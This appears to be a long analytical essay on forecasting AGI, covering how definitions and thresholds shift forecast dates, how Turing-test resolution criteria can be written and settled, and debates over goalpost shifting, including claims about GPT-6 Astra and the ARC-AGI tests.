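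Forecast dates also depend on the threshold. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent time horizon it would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at a steady doubling time of four or seven months accounts for 6 or 11 months of the total change of about a year and a half. A reader who saw only the two dates might attribute the whole change to faster progress.

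In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave more weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The group had found it unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the simple version of the new method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

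The group's full model uses a required uplift of 32 instead of 20. In the simple method, this 60 percent increase adds only three and a half months, because growth is fast and the threshold is already far away. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to eight would add more than a year.

The group's latest dates are from 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two more demanding milestones:

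- A Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

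The November date for automating AI research is earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for automating only the coding. The new evidence moved the forecasts by more than the difference between the two milestones.

### Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts

In late 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's November report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

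Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, The Free Press Journal reported in October in *'It's Soon'*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed training one only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. That test requires far more than typical human ability, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it.

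The forecasts are a year or two apart, and the different definitions could easily explain the whole gap. But neither man said when AI would meet the other's definition, and the "two to three years" forecast has no probability attached, so they might also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The small size of the gap is more striking, given how much harder Hassabis's test sounds. It fits Cotra's view that AI will meet the various definitions of AGI in quick succession.

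### Definition, wording and disagreement

The table groups the comparisons by what differs between the two dates. When only the definition changes, the dates differ by about four years to more than a century, with the smallest gaps for forecasters who expect fast progress. Dates based on the same definition can differ just as much when forecasters disagree about progress.

| What differs | Earlier date | Later date | Gap | Source |
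|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, 2030 | AGI with 90% thresholds, 2050 | 20 years | Forecasting Research Institute, experts |
| Definition | Weak AGI, August 2027 | Strong AGI, October 2033 | 6 years | Barnett, Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Definition | 99% of remote jobs, 2063 | 1,000 times the energy use, 2177 | 114 years | Habryka, Erdil's forecasts |
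| Definition | 99% of remote jobs, 2027 | 1,000 times the energy use, about 2031 | 4 years | *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's forecasts |
| Mostly wording | Every task, 2047 | Every occupation, 2116 | 69 years | Grace and colleagues |
| Form of the question | Every task, asked for a year, 2040 | Every task, asked for a probability, 2057 | 17 years | Grace and colleagues |
| View of progress | 99% of remote jobs, Kokotajlo, 2027 | 99% of remote jobs, Erdil, 2063 | 36 years | Habryka |
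| View of progress | Advanced AI, experts, 2046 | Advanced AI, superforecasters, 2060 | 14 years | Hadshar |
| View of progress | Automated Coder, 2028 | Automated Coder, 2050 | 22 years | METR |
| Time of forecast | Strong AGI, April 2030 | Strong AGI, October 2033 | 3.5 years | Metaculus, February and October 2025 |
| Definition and forecaster | Minimal AGI, 65% before 2028 | Hassabis's AGI, late 2028 to late 2029 | 1 to 2 years | Digg and The Free Press Journal |

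## Writing the criterion so that it can be settled

Forecasters who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether a machine has met it. Resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecasting question or bet, are meant to prevent these disputes. They have often failed with Turing-style tests, for several reasons.

### A contest that ended

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year. The organisers reserved a silver medal for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person, but no program ever won it.

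*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person for 25 minutes. A chatbot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. As the post points out, even a perfect bot would sometimes lose. It would fool at least two of the four judges only 69 percent of the time.

In a forum post, *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), the organiser called the traditional contest unsustainable because it needed sponsors and its venue, Bletchley Park, got too little public exposure to attract them. Entrants could still arrange a classic contest among themselves, but without medals. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports that the last event was part of a public exhibition with 17 chatbots. Visitors knew they were talking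 to machines, so no program could win by passing as a person.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened after the contest had ceased to exist. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" after about a month.

The platform's much more popular question about weak AGI survived because it accepts a test equivalent to the silver standard, but somebody then has to decide which tests are equivalent.

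### What "silver" meant

The Loebner rules kept changing. Judges had five minutes per witness in 2003, at least 20 minutes per pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes per pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. The judges varied too. In 2015 they were two journalists, a film director and a writer.

Metaculus's administrators eventually ruled that "silver" meant an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They based this on old contest transcripts in which chatbots had to answer Winograd schema questions, where only common sense can settle what a pronoun in a sentence refers to.

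The ruling is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) documents a selection round in which the organisers asked every program a fixed list of questions. A hard question from such a list is little evidence of how much the judges in the final knew about AI.

GPT-4.5's 2025 result would be a strong candidate for passing the "silver" test if uninformed judges and short games were enough, but it doesn't meet the standard in the ruling. When Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed, its 791 forecasters gave a median of 60 percent, with the middle half between 40 and 75 percent. Some of that spread may come from disagreement about the rule.

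The word "reliably" causes a similar problem in the strong AGI question. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the criteria, a single demonstration is enough if the administrators think the test was well designed. A machine with a 30 percent chance of passing each attempt isn't reliable, but it has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

### Eugene Goostman and the low bar

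The 2014 event at which the chatbot Eugene Goostman "passed" used a clear but poor criterion. According to the organisers' announcement, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program had to be mistaken for a human in more than 30 percent of five-minute conversations. Each of 30 judges compared five programs with people, one pair at a time. Goostman fooled 10 judges, or 33 percent.

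Eugene Goostman owed much of its success to its persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian. Vladimir Veselov, who led the development, explained that a 13-year-old can claim to know anything, but is young enough that gaps in his knowledge seem reasonable. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reports the complaint that the persona masked odd replies. In Russoft's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), Veselov says the program "simply imitates a human".

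The result didn't impress either side of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kapor, asked whether the test was rigorous enough to settle their bet, answered "Not at all". Kurzweil, who stood to win, also found the program lacking.

The event's fault was its 30 percent threshold, but the organisers got some things right. They left the topics open, had judges compare each program with a person, and brought in an outside adjudicator. In the *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* thread, Robby Garner, a former Loebner winner, defended the event as the closest he could remember to a fair test with enough ordinary judges. The persona was also within the rules, since Turing's game allows the machine to bluff.

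Thirty judges were also too few. With one fewer success, Goostman would have scored exactly 30 percent and failed. A program that fools 25 percent of judges on average has a 20 percent chance of fooling at least 10 out of 30. If all five programs had been that good, there would have been about a two in three chance that at least one would "pass". Goostman had scored 25 percent in 2008 and 29 percent in 2012 in earlier attempts. A criterion therefore needs to limit the number of entrants and attempts as well as set a threshold.

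### A test nobody runs

Short tests are cheap. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) paid 158 Prolific participants $13.75 each, or about $2,200 in total. They left longer tests and expert judges to future work.

A session of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet has at least three trials. Each trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the human foils' time, so a session takes at least 126 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, a session would cost at least $25,200, more than the $20,000 stake. Whoever calls an early session has to raise the money, and the rules don't name anyone to pay for the final session in 2029.

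Few institutions have a reason to run a long expert test. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), AI researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. A machine might therefore be able to pass a long expert test years before anyone records a pass.

To avoid the delay, Manifold's *AGI When?* asks when a system *capable* of passing will first exist, whether or not anyone tests it. But then somebody has to judge the capability without a test result, which brings back the problem of interpretation. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* instead resolves when the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces a winner. An announcement is easy to check, but this criterion doesn't cover the case where the foundation makes none.

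Publication adds a further delay. Jones and Bergen's five-minute results took 14 months to go from preprint to journal, so the answer to a question about the date of a "credible" publication could shift by that much, depending on whether preprints count.

### Leaving the decision to a panel

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a contract clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. According to a 2024 press report that Willison cites, the companies had agreed on a financial test that required OpenAI's systems to be able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Even this test requires judgment, because a company's accounts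 don't show how much its systems are able to earn.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

The announcement didn't define the criterion, name the panel or explain how it would vote. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the experts would decide, which never had to be answered. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which the payments run through 2030, are capped and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both take this to mean the AGI condition is gone.

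The companies replaced an event that was hard to verify with a calendar date. A forecaster can't do that, because the event is what they are forecasting. But the research-rights clause also had a fallback date in case the panel never reached a verdict, and that is worth copying.

### Safeguards

Testers should publish a time-stamped copy of the full pass rule before the first game, so that nobody can pick a convenient rule afterwards. The rule should also specify the language and the kind of judge, because a model that passes in one setting may not pass in other social worlds, as Segersven and Henttonen stressed after their test in Finland.

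The rules that Kurzweil published give the decision to a committee of three. Each bettor takes a seat or appoints someone, and those two choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. This works well for a dispute because neither side has a majority on its own. One weakness is that the committee writes its own procedure for breaking deadlocks, and it may already be deadlocked when it has to write one.

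**Limiting rule changes.** Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules only by agreement, and only on four grounds:

- The rules contradict themselves.
- They conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence.
- They are unfair.
- They are infeasible.

Contradictions and infeasible steps are fairly easy to recognise, but almost any unwelcome result could look unfair or contrary to Turing's intent. The main protection is that both men have to agree, but this is lost if either is unavailable, because the committee then makes the decision. The rules also set no time limit on changes, so they could change between a test and the verdict.

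A criterion should fix the machine's tools as well as its prompt. In the Loebner thread, one chatbot maker compared internet access to taking an exam with a cheat sheet, and worried that a person online could be helping the machine. The criterion should also set limits on the people in the test. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules use "human" as people understood the term in 2001, and require that no machine has enhanced the person's intelligence. Tying the definition to a year keeps its meaning from changing.

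### A criterion in full

The following example is for the question "When will an AI pass a two-hour test with expert judges?"

1. **Format.** The judge exchanges typed messages in English with two hidden witnesses for two hours, then chooses the one more likely to be human.
2. **Judges.** Fifty people take part, each with at least two years' work on building or testing language models. None works for the developer of the machine.
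3. **Human witnesses.** They meet the same standard, don't know the judges, use no AI and try to show that they are human. Judges and witnesses earn a bonus for each correct choice.
4. **Games.** Each judge plays four games in random order: two against the candidate machine, one against a reference machine and one against a human control.
5. **Threshold.** The candidate passes if judges choose it as the human in at least 44 of its 100 games.
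6. **Reference machine.** This is a stored copy of Llama 3.1 405B without a persona. The test is void unless judges identify it in at least 32 of 50 games.
7. **Human control group.** In 50 games, a person takes the machine's place and follows the instructions given to the candidate. The test is void if judges choose these people in 18 or fewer games.
8. **Prompts and tools.** The developer files the prompt, settings and software a week before the test and can't change them. The prompt may include recent news. The machine has no internet access and no human help.
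9. **Attempts.** The committee tests one candidate per calendar year, and may repeat a void test once.
10. **Decision.** One committee member expects a pass before the deadline, one doubts it, and those two choose a third before registration. A majority decides within 60 days of the last game.
11. **Changes.** The committee may correct a contradiction or an impossible step, by unanimous vote, before it registers that year's test. It may not change the threshold.
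12. **Date.** A pass counts from the day of the last game. The committee publishes all the results within six months.
13. **Deadline and fallback.** The question runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2032. The sponsor deposits the cost of one test at the start. If nobody has completed a valid test by the end of 2031, the committee spends the deposit on one in 2032. If that test doesn't produce a valid result either, the question is void and doesn't resolve as "no".

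The threshold of 44 wins is a compromise between precision and budget. Showing that judges are right less than 55 percent of the time takes about 1,100 games. If each game lasts two hours and the judge and witness are each paid $200 an hour, those games would cost $880,000, not counting controls. With 100 games, testers can rule out an accuracy of 65 percent or more. The whole test, including controls, takes 900 hours of paid time and costs $180,000, about 80 times what Jones and Bergen paid their Prolific participants.

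| How often judges identify the machine in the long run | Chance that it wins at least 44 of 100 games |
|---|---|
| 50% (perfect imitator) | 90% |
| 55% | 62% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 65% | 4% |

These figures treat the games as independent, which is why each judge meets the candidate only twice. Bad luck in the human control group also voids about 3 percent of fair tests, so a perfect imitator has about an 87 percent chance of a valid pass on the first try.

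The human controls address the complaint that people might do as well as GPT-4.5 if they too played a slangy 19-year-old. If experts easily spot a person who follows the machine's instructions, the instructions are the problem and the test is unfair to the machine. The reference machine is used to check that the judges are paying attention. It has to be a model whose weights anyone can store, because companies withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

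The limit on attempts matters because repeated tests increase the chance of at least one pass. A machine that judges identify 65 percent of the time would have a 4 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 21 percent chance of passing at least one of six annual tests. With monthly tests over the same six years, that chance would rise to 94 percent. The drawback of annual testing is that a pass may come up to a year after the machine first becomes good enough.

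### Publishing several dates

A forecaster can give dates for several thresholds on the same test, which shows readers how much the forecast depends on the threshold. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks the best machine would win 10 percent of these games in January 2027. The forecaster expects its log-odds of winning to rise by 0.7 a year, with a one-in-four chance of a rise below 0.4 and a one-in-four chance of a rise above 1.2.

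| What the best machine can do | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an even chance of winning 30 games | February 2028 | November 2028 | April 2030 |
| Has an even chance of winning 44 games | August 2028 | October 2029 | November 2031 |
| Has a 90% chance of winning 44 games | October 2028 | February 2030 | June 2032 |

Raising the threshold from 30 wins to 44 delays the median forecast date by 11 months, and raising the required reliability from 50 to 90 percent adds another four. Uncertainty about the pace of progress matters more. For a 50 percent chance of 44 wins, the middle half of the forecast dates spans more than three years. The table has no row for 99 percent reliability because even a perfect imitator would win 44 or more only 90 percent of the time.

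The table gives dates for when a machine will be good enough to pass, so the forecaster should state separately how likely it is that anyone will run the test. For a question without a deposit, that chance might be 60 percent by the end of 2032. If the chance that a machine is good enough by then is 80 percent, and the two are independent, the chance of a recorded pass is at most 48 percent. A forecaster who published only the median date for a recorded pass would have to put it after 2032, despite expecting a machine to be good enough in 2029.

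Testers can help by publishing the number of wins along with the verdict. A machine that won 38 games would fail this criterion, but a reader who cares about fraud and uses a threshold of 30 would know that it had already met that lower threshold.

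## Judging whether a changed criterion is goalpost shifting

Careful resolution criteria can settle whether a machine passed a test, but people may still decide afterwards that the pass means less than they had expected, or choose a harder test for the next forecast. Changing the criterion is goalpost shifting if a machine has already met it, or nearly met it, and nobody has a good reason for the change.

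Goalpost shifting can make a forecast impossible to refute. If a forecaster expects AI to meet a criterion in five years, but each year replaces it with one that should take a year longer, the forecast date will stay five years away however fast machines improve. But refusing to revise a bad criterion is also a mistake. A forecaster who had adopted the 30 percent threshold and stuck to it would have had to count Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old, as a success in 2014.

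### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an "odd paradox" in 2004, because the field gets credit only for what it hasn't yet done. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a slightly different point in 2002, that people tend to call a system just computation once they understand how it works.

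According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people redefine "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and much less so afterward. This change looks suspect because of its timing. Chess programs had worked by searching through possible moves since the 1950s, so anyone who thought that search wasn't intelligence could have said so long before Kasparov lost.

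Turing also expected that experts would tend to explain a machine's intelligence away. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) cites his 1948 report, where he observed that people are little tempted to imagine intelligence in a machine if they can explain and predict its behaviour. The paper suggests that this is one reason he wanted average interrogators. Another is that a machine's success with ordinary judges would mark a change in how the public saw machines.

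### What experiments have found

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes people's ideas of what makes them human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their list of 20 human attributes. Ten are shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

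In the main experiment, Santoro and Monin had half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. The same happened in further experiments, including one in which participants heard only that AI was improving. Santoro and Monin report nearly 5,000 participants across the four experiments.

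This supports only half of Hofstadter's charge. Readers of the AI article placed more value on what machines couldn't do, but they didn't place less value on logic or language, which people share with AI. Santoro and Monin had predicted both effects.

The ratings also differ from a pass rule, because somebody can decide that humour matters more to being human and still accept that a machine has passed a test of reasoning. The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

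A later preprint, *Moving the Goal Posts*, reports that after ChatGPT's release, people on Reddit art forums and critics on Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In its preregistered experiment, participants who rated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one cared more about such criteria when judging the human's work than participants who had seen only human-made sculptures. The changed standard can therefore apply to people's work as well as machines', which makes it a real change of taste rather than a special rule for keeping machines out. AI's progress still caused the change, so a forecaster whose criterion depends on human taste should expect that criterion to drift.

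### The *Nature* comment

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of Jones and Bergen.) They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.

They think critics ask more of machines than of people. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four worked together, reports their view that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of working, or abilities beyond those of people. No individual person has the first two. Johnson also reports their complaint that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of a person before calling them intelligent.

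Instead of a single test, they propose three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers and very few people have reached the third. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they also say that no clear line separates general intelligence from its absence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. That is a reasonable philosophical position, but a forecaster can't date an event that has no threshold. The tiers are more useful to forecasters than the conclusion, because forecasters could date each tier separately.

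### Replies to the comment

Philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous page found several weak points. Daniel Story noticed that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics who mention bodies and motor skills of anthropocentric bias. If human abilities are the standard, the critics can fairly ask why motor skills don't count.

Tim Maudlin objected to judging machines and people by the same outward evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If the shopper learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. In Maudlin's view, knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should likewise make us demand more evidence from it than from a person.

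Maudlin is right that the source of the evidence matters, but we don't have to settle how much it matters on principle. We trust a few signs of intelligence in people because human abilities tend to go together. A mathematics olympiad gold medallist can almost certainly follow a film or count the mugs in a picture. Researchers can measure whether a language model's abilities go together in the same way, and the answer has been changing quickly.

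Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that it is false to compare language models and human minds as two black boxes, because only the human mind is one. In Vannacci's view, engineers know in general terms that language models work by predicting tokens statistically, and this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. Establishing general intelligence would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

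This comes close to Brooks's complaint that people stop seeing intelligence once they understand a system. It also sets a condition no working machine could meet, since a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people would fail to meet it too. Vannacci says artificial general intelligence isn't impossible in principle, but the reply gives engineers no way to demonstrate it.

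Another reply came from Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that the *Nature* comment treats high test scores as general intelligence. In their experiments, language models often reached the same verdicts as people about how reliable a news source was, but stayed confident where thin evidence made people hesitate. The matching verdicts hid this difference, which would matter in use.

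Some of their other evidence is weaker, though their point about confidence and reliability doesn't depend on it. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, even though they object to companies defining AGI in economic terms. They also play down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, arguing that some were obscure rather than deep. That argument doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, for which an internal OpenAI model produced a computer-checked proof in September 2026.

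### When a test turns out to be a poor proxy

The best defence against the charge of goalpost shifting is that the test was only a proxy for what people cared about. People used chess as a proxy for thinking because good chess players think well. Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without being able to do anything else, so it made sense to stop using chess that way. *AI Evaluation* (2014) argues more generally that AI systems often solve a task without intelligence, so testers should judge specialised systems by how well they do their task and general ones by their ability to solve problems that are new to them.

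There is evidence that the short Turing test has the same fault. Jones and Bergen found in 2024 that the reasons judges gave for their verdicts had more to do with linguistic style and social and emotional cues than with traditional ideas of intelligence. Judges in that study and in the later three-party experiments made a lot of small talk and rarely tested what a witness knew. The persona prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any better at reasoning.

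The test is still useful to anyone worried about fraud. If Turing wanted ordinary judges so that a pass would mark a change in public perception, it served that purpose too. The mistake is to infer general intelligence from a pass.

This defence is always available, which makes it easy to misuse. People can call any task a bad proxy if a machine masters it by an unexpected route, and machines nearly always take an unexpected route. So we need a way to tell good uses of the defence from bad ones.

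The essay *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between revisions that lead to new predictions and revisions that only protect a theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Newtonian astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers had kept adding epicycles to save the theory that everything circles the Earth, and these fitted the known data but predicted nothing new. By analogy, a critic of AI who revises a criterion should come away with a new instrument and a new prediction, not just more reasons why the latest success doesn't count.

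The essay also explains why some good reasons become apparent only after a machine succeeds. In a seminar on AI companions, a student who had text-only friendships with people online realised that those friends would expect to meet if one of them travelled nearby. The student hadn't noticed this expectation until AI friends, who can't meet anyone, revealed it.

### Whether the meaning of AGI has changed

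Critics of AI companies make the opposite charge, that the companies are moving the goalposts nearer. Marcus says in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that the definition of AGI has long been reasonably clear. In May 2023 he described AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped coin the term, both approved the wording.

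Marcus lists several ways in which others have departed from it. OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work as the standard. Separate specialised systems could in principle do that work one job at a time, without any of them being general. The reported $100 billion profit test leaves out cognition, and Marcus remarks that by this definition the iPhone achieved AGI long ago. Some people claim AGI has been achieved by fitting the definition to what AI can already do, and others write about AGI without defining it.

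His example of declaring victory too early is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. On this view, later models would be much better, but the models of 2023 were already general.

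The dispute is partly about two different scales. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser explains that a system can be broad or narrow, and also good or bad at what it does. A pocket calculator is narrow and superhuman, while the first large language models were broad and barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas thinks that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. If so, the bar for AGI has risen since 2023, whereas Marcus complains that it has been lowered.

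Marcus's claim that the meaning of AGI has been stable is only partly convincing. The general idea has lasted, but "comparable to human intelligence" sets no numerical threshold, so two people can both accept it and still expect AGI decades apart. Marcus also cites "generally smarter than humans" as OpenAI's earlier and better definition, but that phrase came five years after the 2018 charter, which contains the economic definition. The economic definition therefore can't have been a retreat from it.

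Standards have come down in some fields. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) gives the example of machine translation. Early researchers, who had intelligence gathering in mind, measured how far a program's accuracy fell short of 100 percent. By 2017 most people wanted the gist of a web page, so the field measured how far accuracy was above zero. Darwiche thought this was a healthy change that had made useful products possible. It becomes a problem when people announce success by the new standard and let listeners assume they mean the old one.

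### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The two charges came into conflict in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

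On the 6th, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips it used to train Astra, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reported that Huang had made the same claim in March, more than five months before Astra's release, and if he was right then, AGI can't have arrived with Astra.

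Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) agrees that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman's omission is odd because in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he praises Turing for replacing an undefined word with an operational test.

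The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, assessed Astra against tests that others had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test and the Nilsson Employment Test. The coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the employment test requires a machine to do people's jobs. For the imitation game, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

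Astra's results on more ordinary benchmarks varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which tests research mathematics, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of office work. With a threshold of 80 percent, Astra would pass only the first. The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof, but a more capable internal model found it.

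Other sceptics used weaker arguments. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but the test is unfair, because anybody can find a simple question that Astra gets wrong and could find one for most adults too. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra did better on one try than a single person did.

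### Replacing each ARC test

The most detailed independent evidence about Astra came from ARC Prize, an organisation that has replaced its own test twice. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its ARC-AGI tests are abstract puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. They are meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so when machines close the gap on one version, ARC Prize designs another around something people still do better.

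| Version | What was new | Human results | AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a rule from a few examples | Two people scored 97% and 98% | About 5% at release, about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (early 2025) | Interpreting symbols and combining rules | At least two people solved every task | Near human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring a game without instructions | People can solve every game | 0.26% at launch, 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

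The human figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and ARC Prize's pages, and most of the AI results for the first two versions come from *Summits and Goalposts*. The first version lasted about five years, the second about one year and the third about five months. A forecaster who switched to the newest version each time would have gained less delay with each switch.

Astra's two scores on the third version come from two ways of connecting the model to the games. With the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the other. The second setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

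Those are the best scores from each setup, at different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent. If we treat them as success rates, changing the setup added 3.7 to the log-odds, more than twice as much as the persona prompt added to those of GPT-4.5's win rate. Under a threshold of 80 or 95 percent, the same model passes or fails depending on how the setup stores its reasoning.

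ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and it will publish both scores from now on. That seems right, because the higher score is more useful for learning what a customer can do with Astra, and the lower one is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

With the second setup, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, described a different kind of efficiency to Musser, saying that a truly intelligent system should be able to read far less than a person and learn much better. Astra learned the games quickly, but only after training on an enormous amount of data, which the action count doesn't include.

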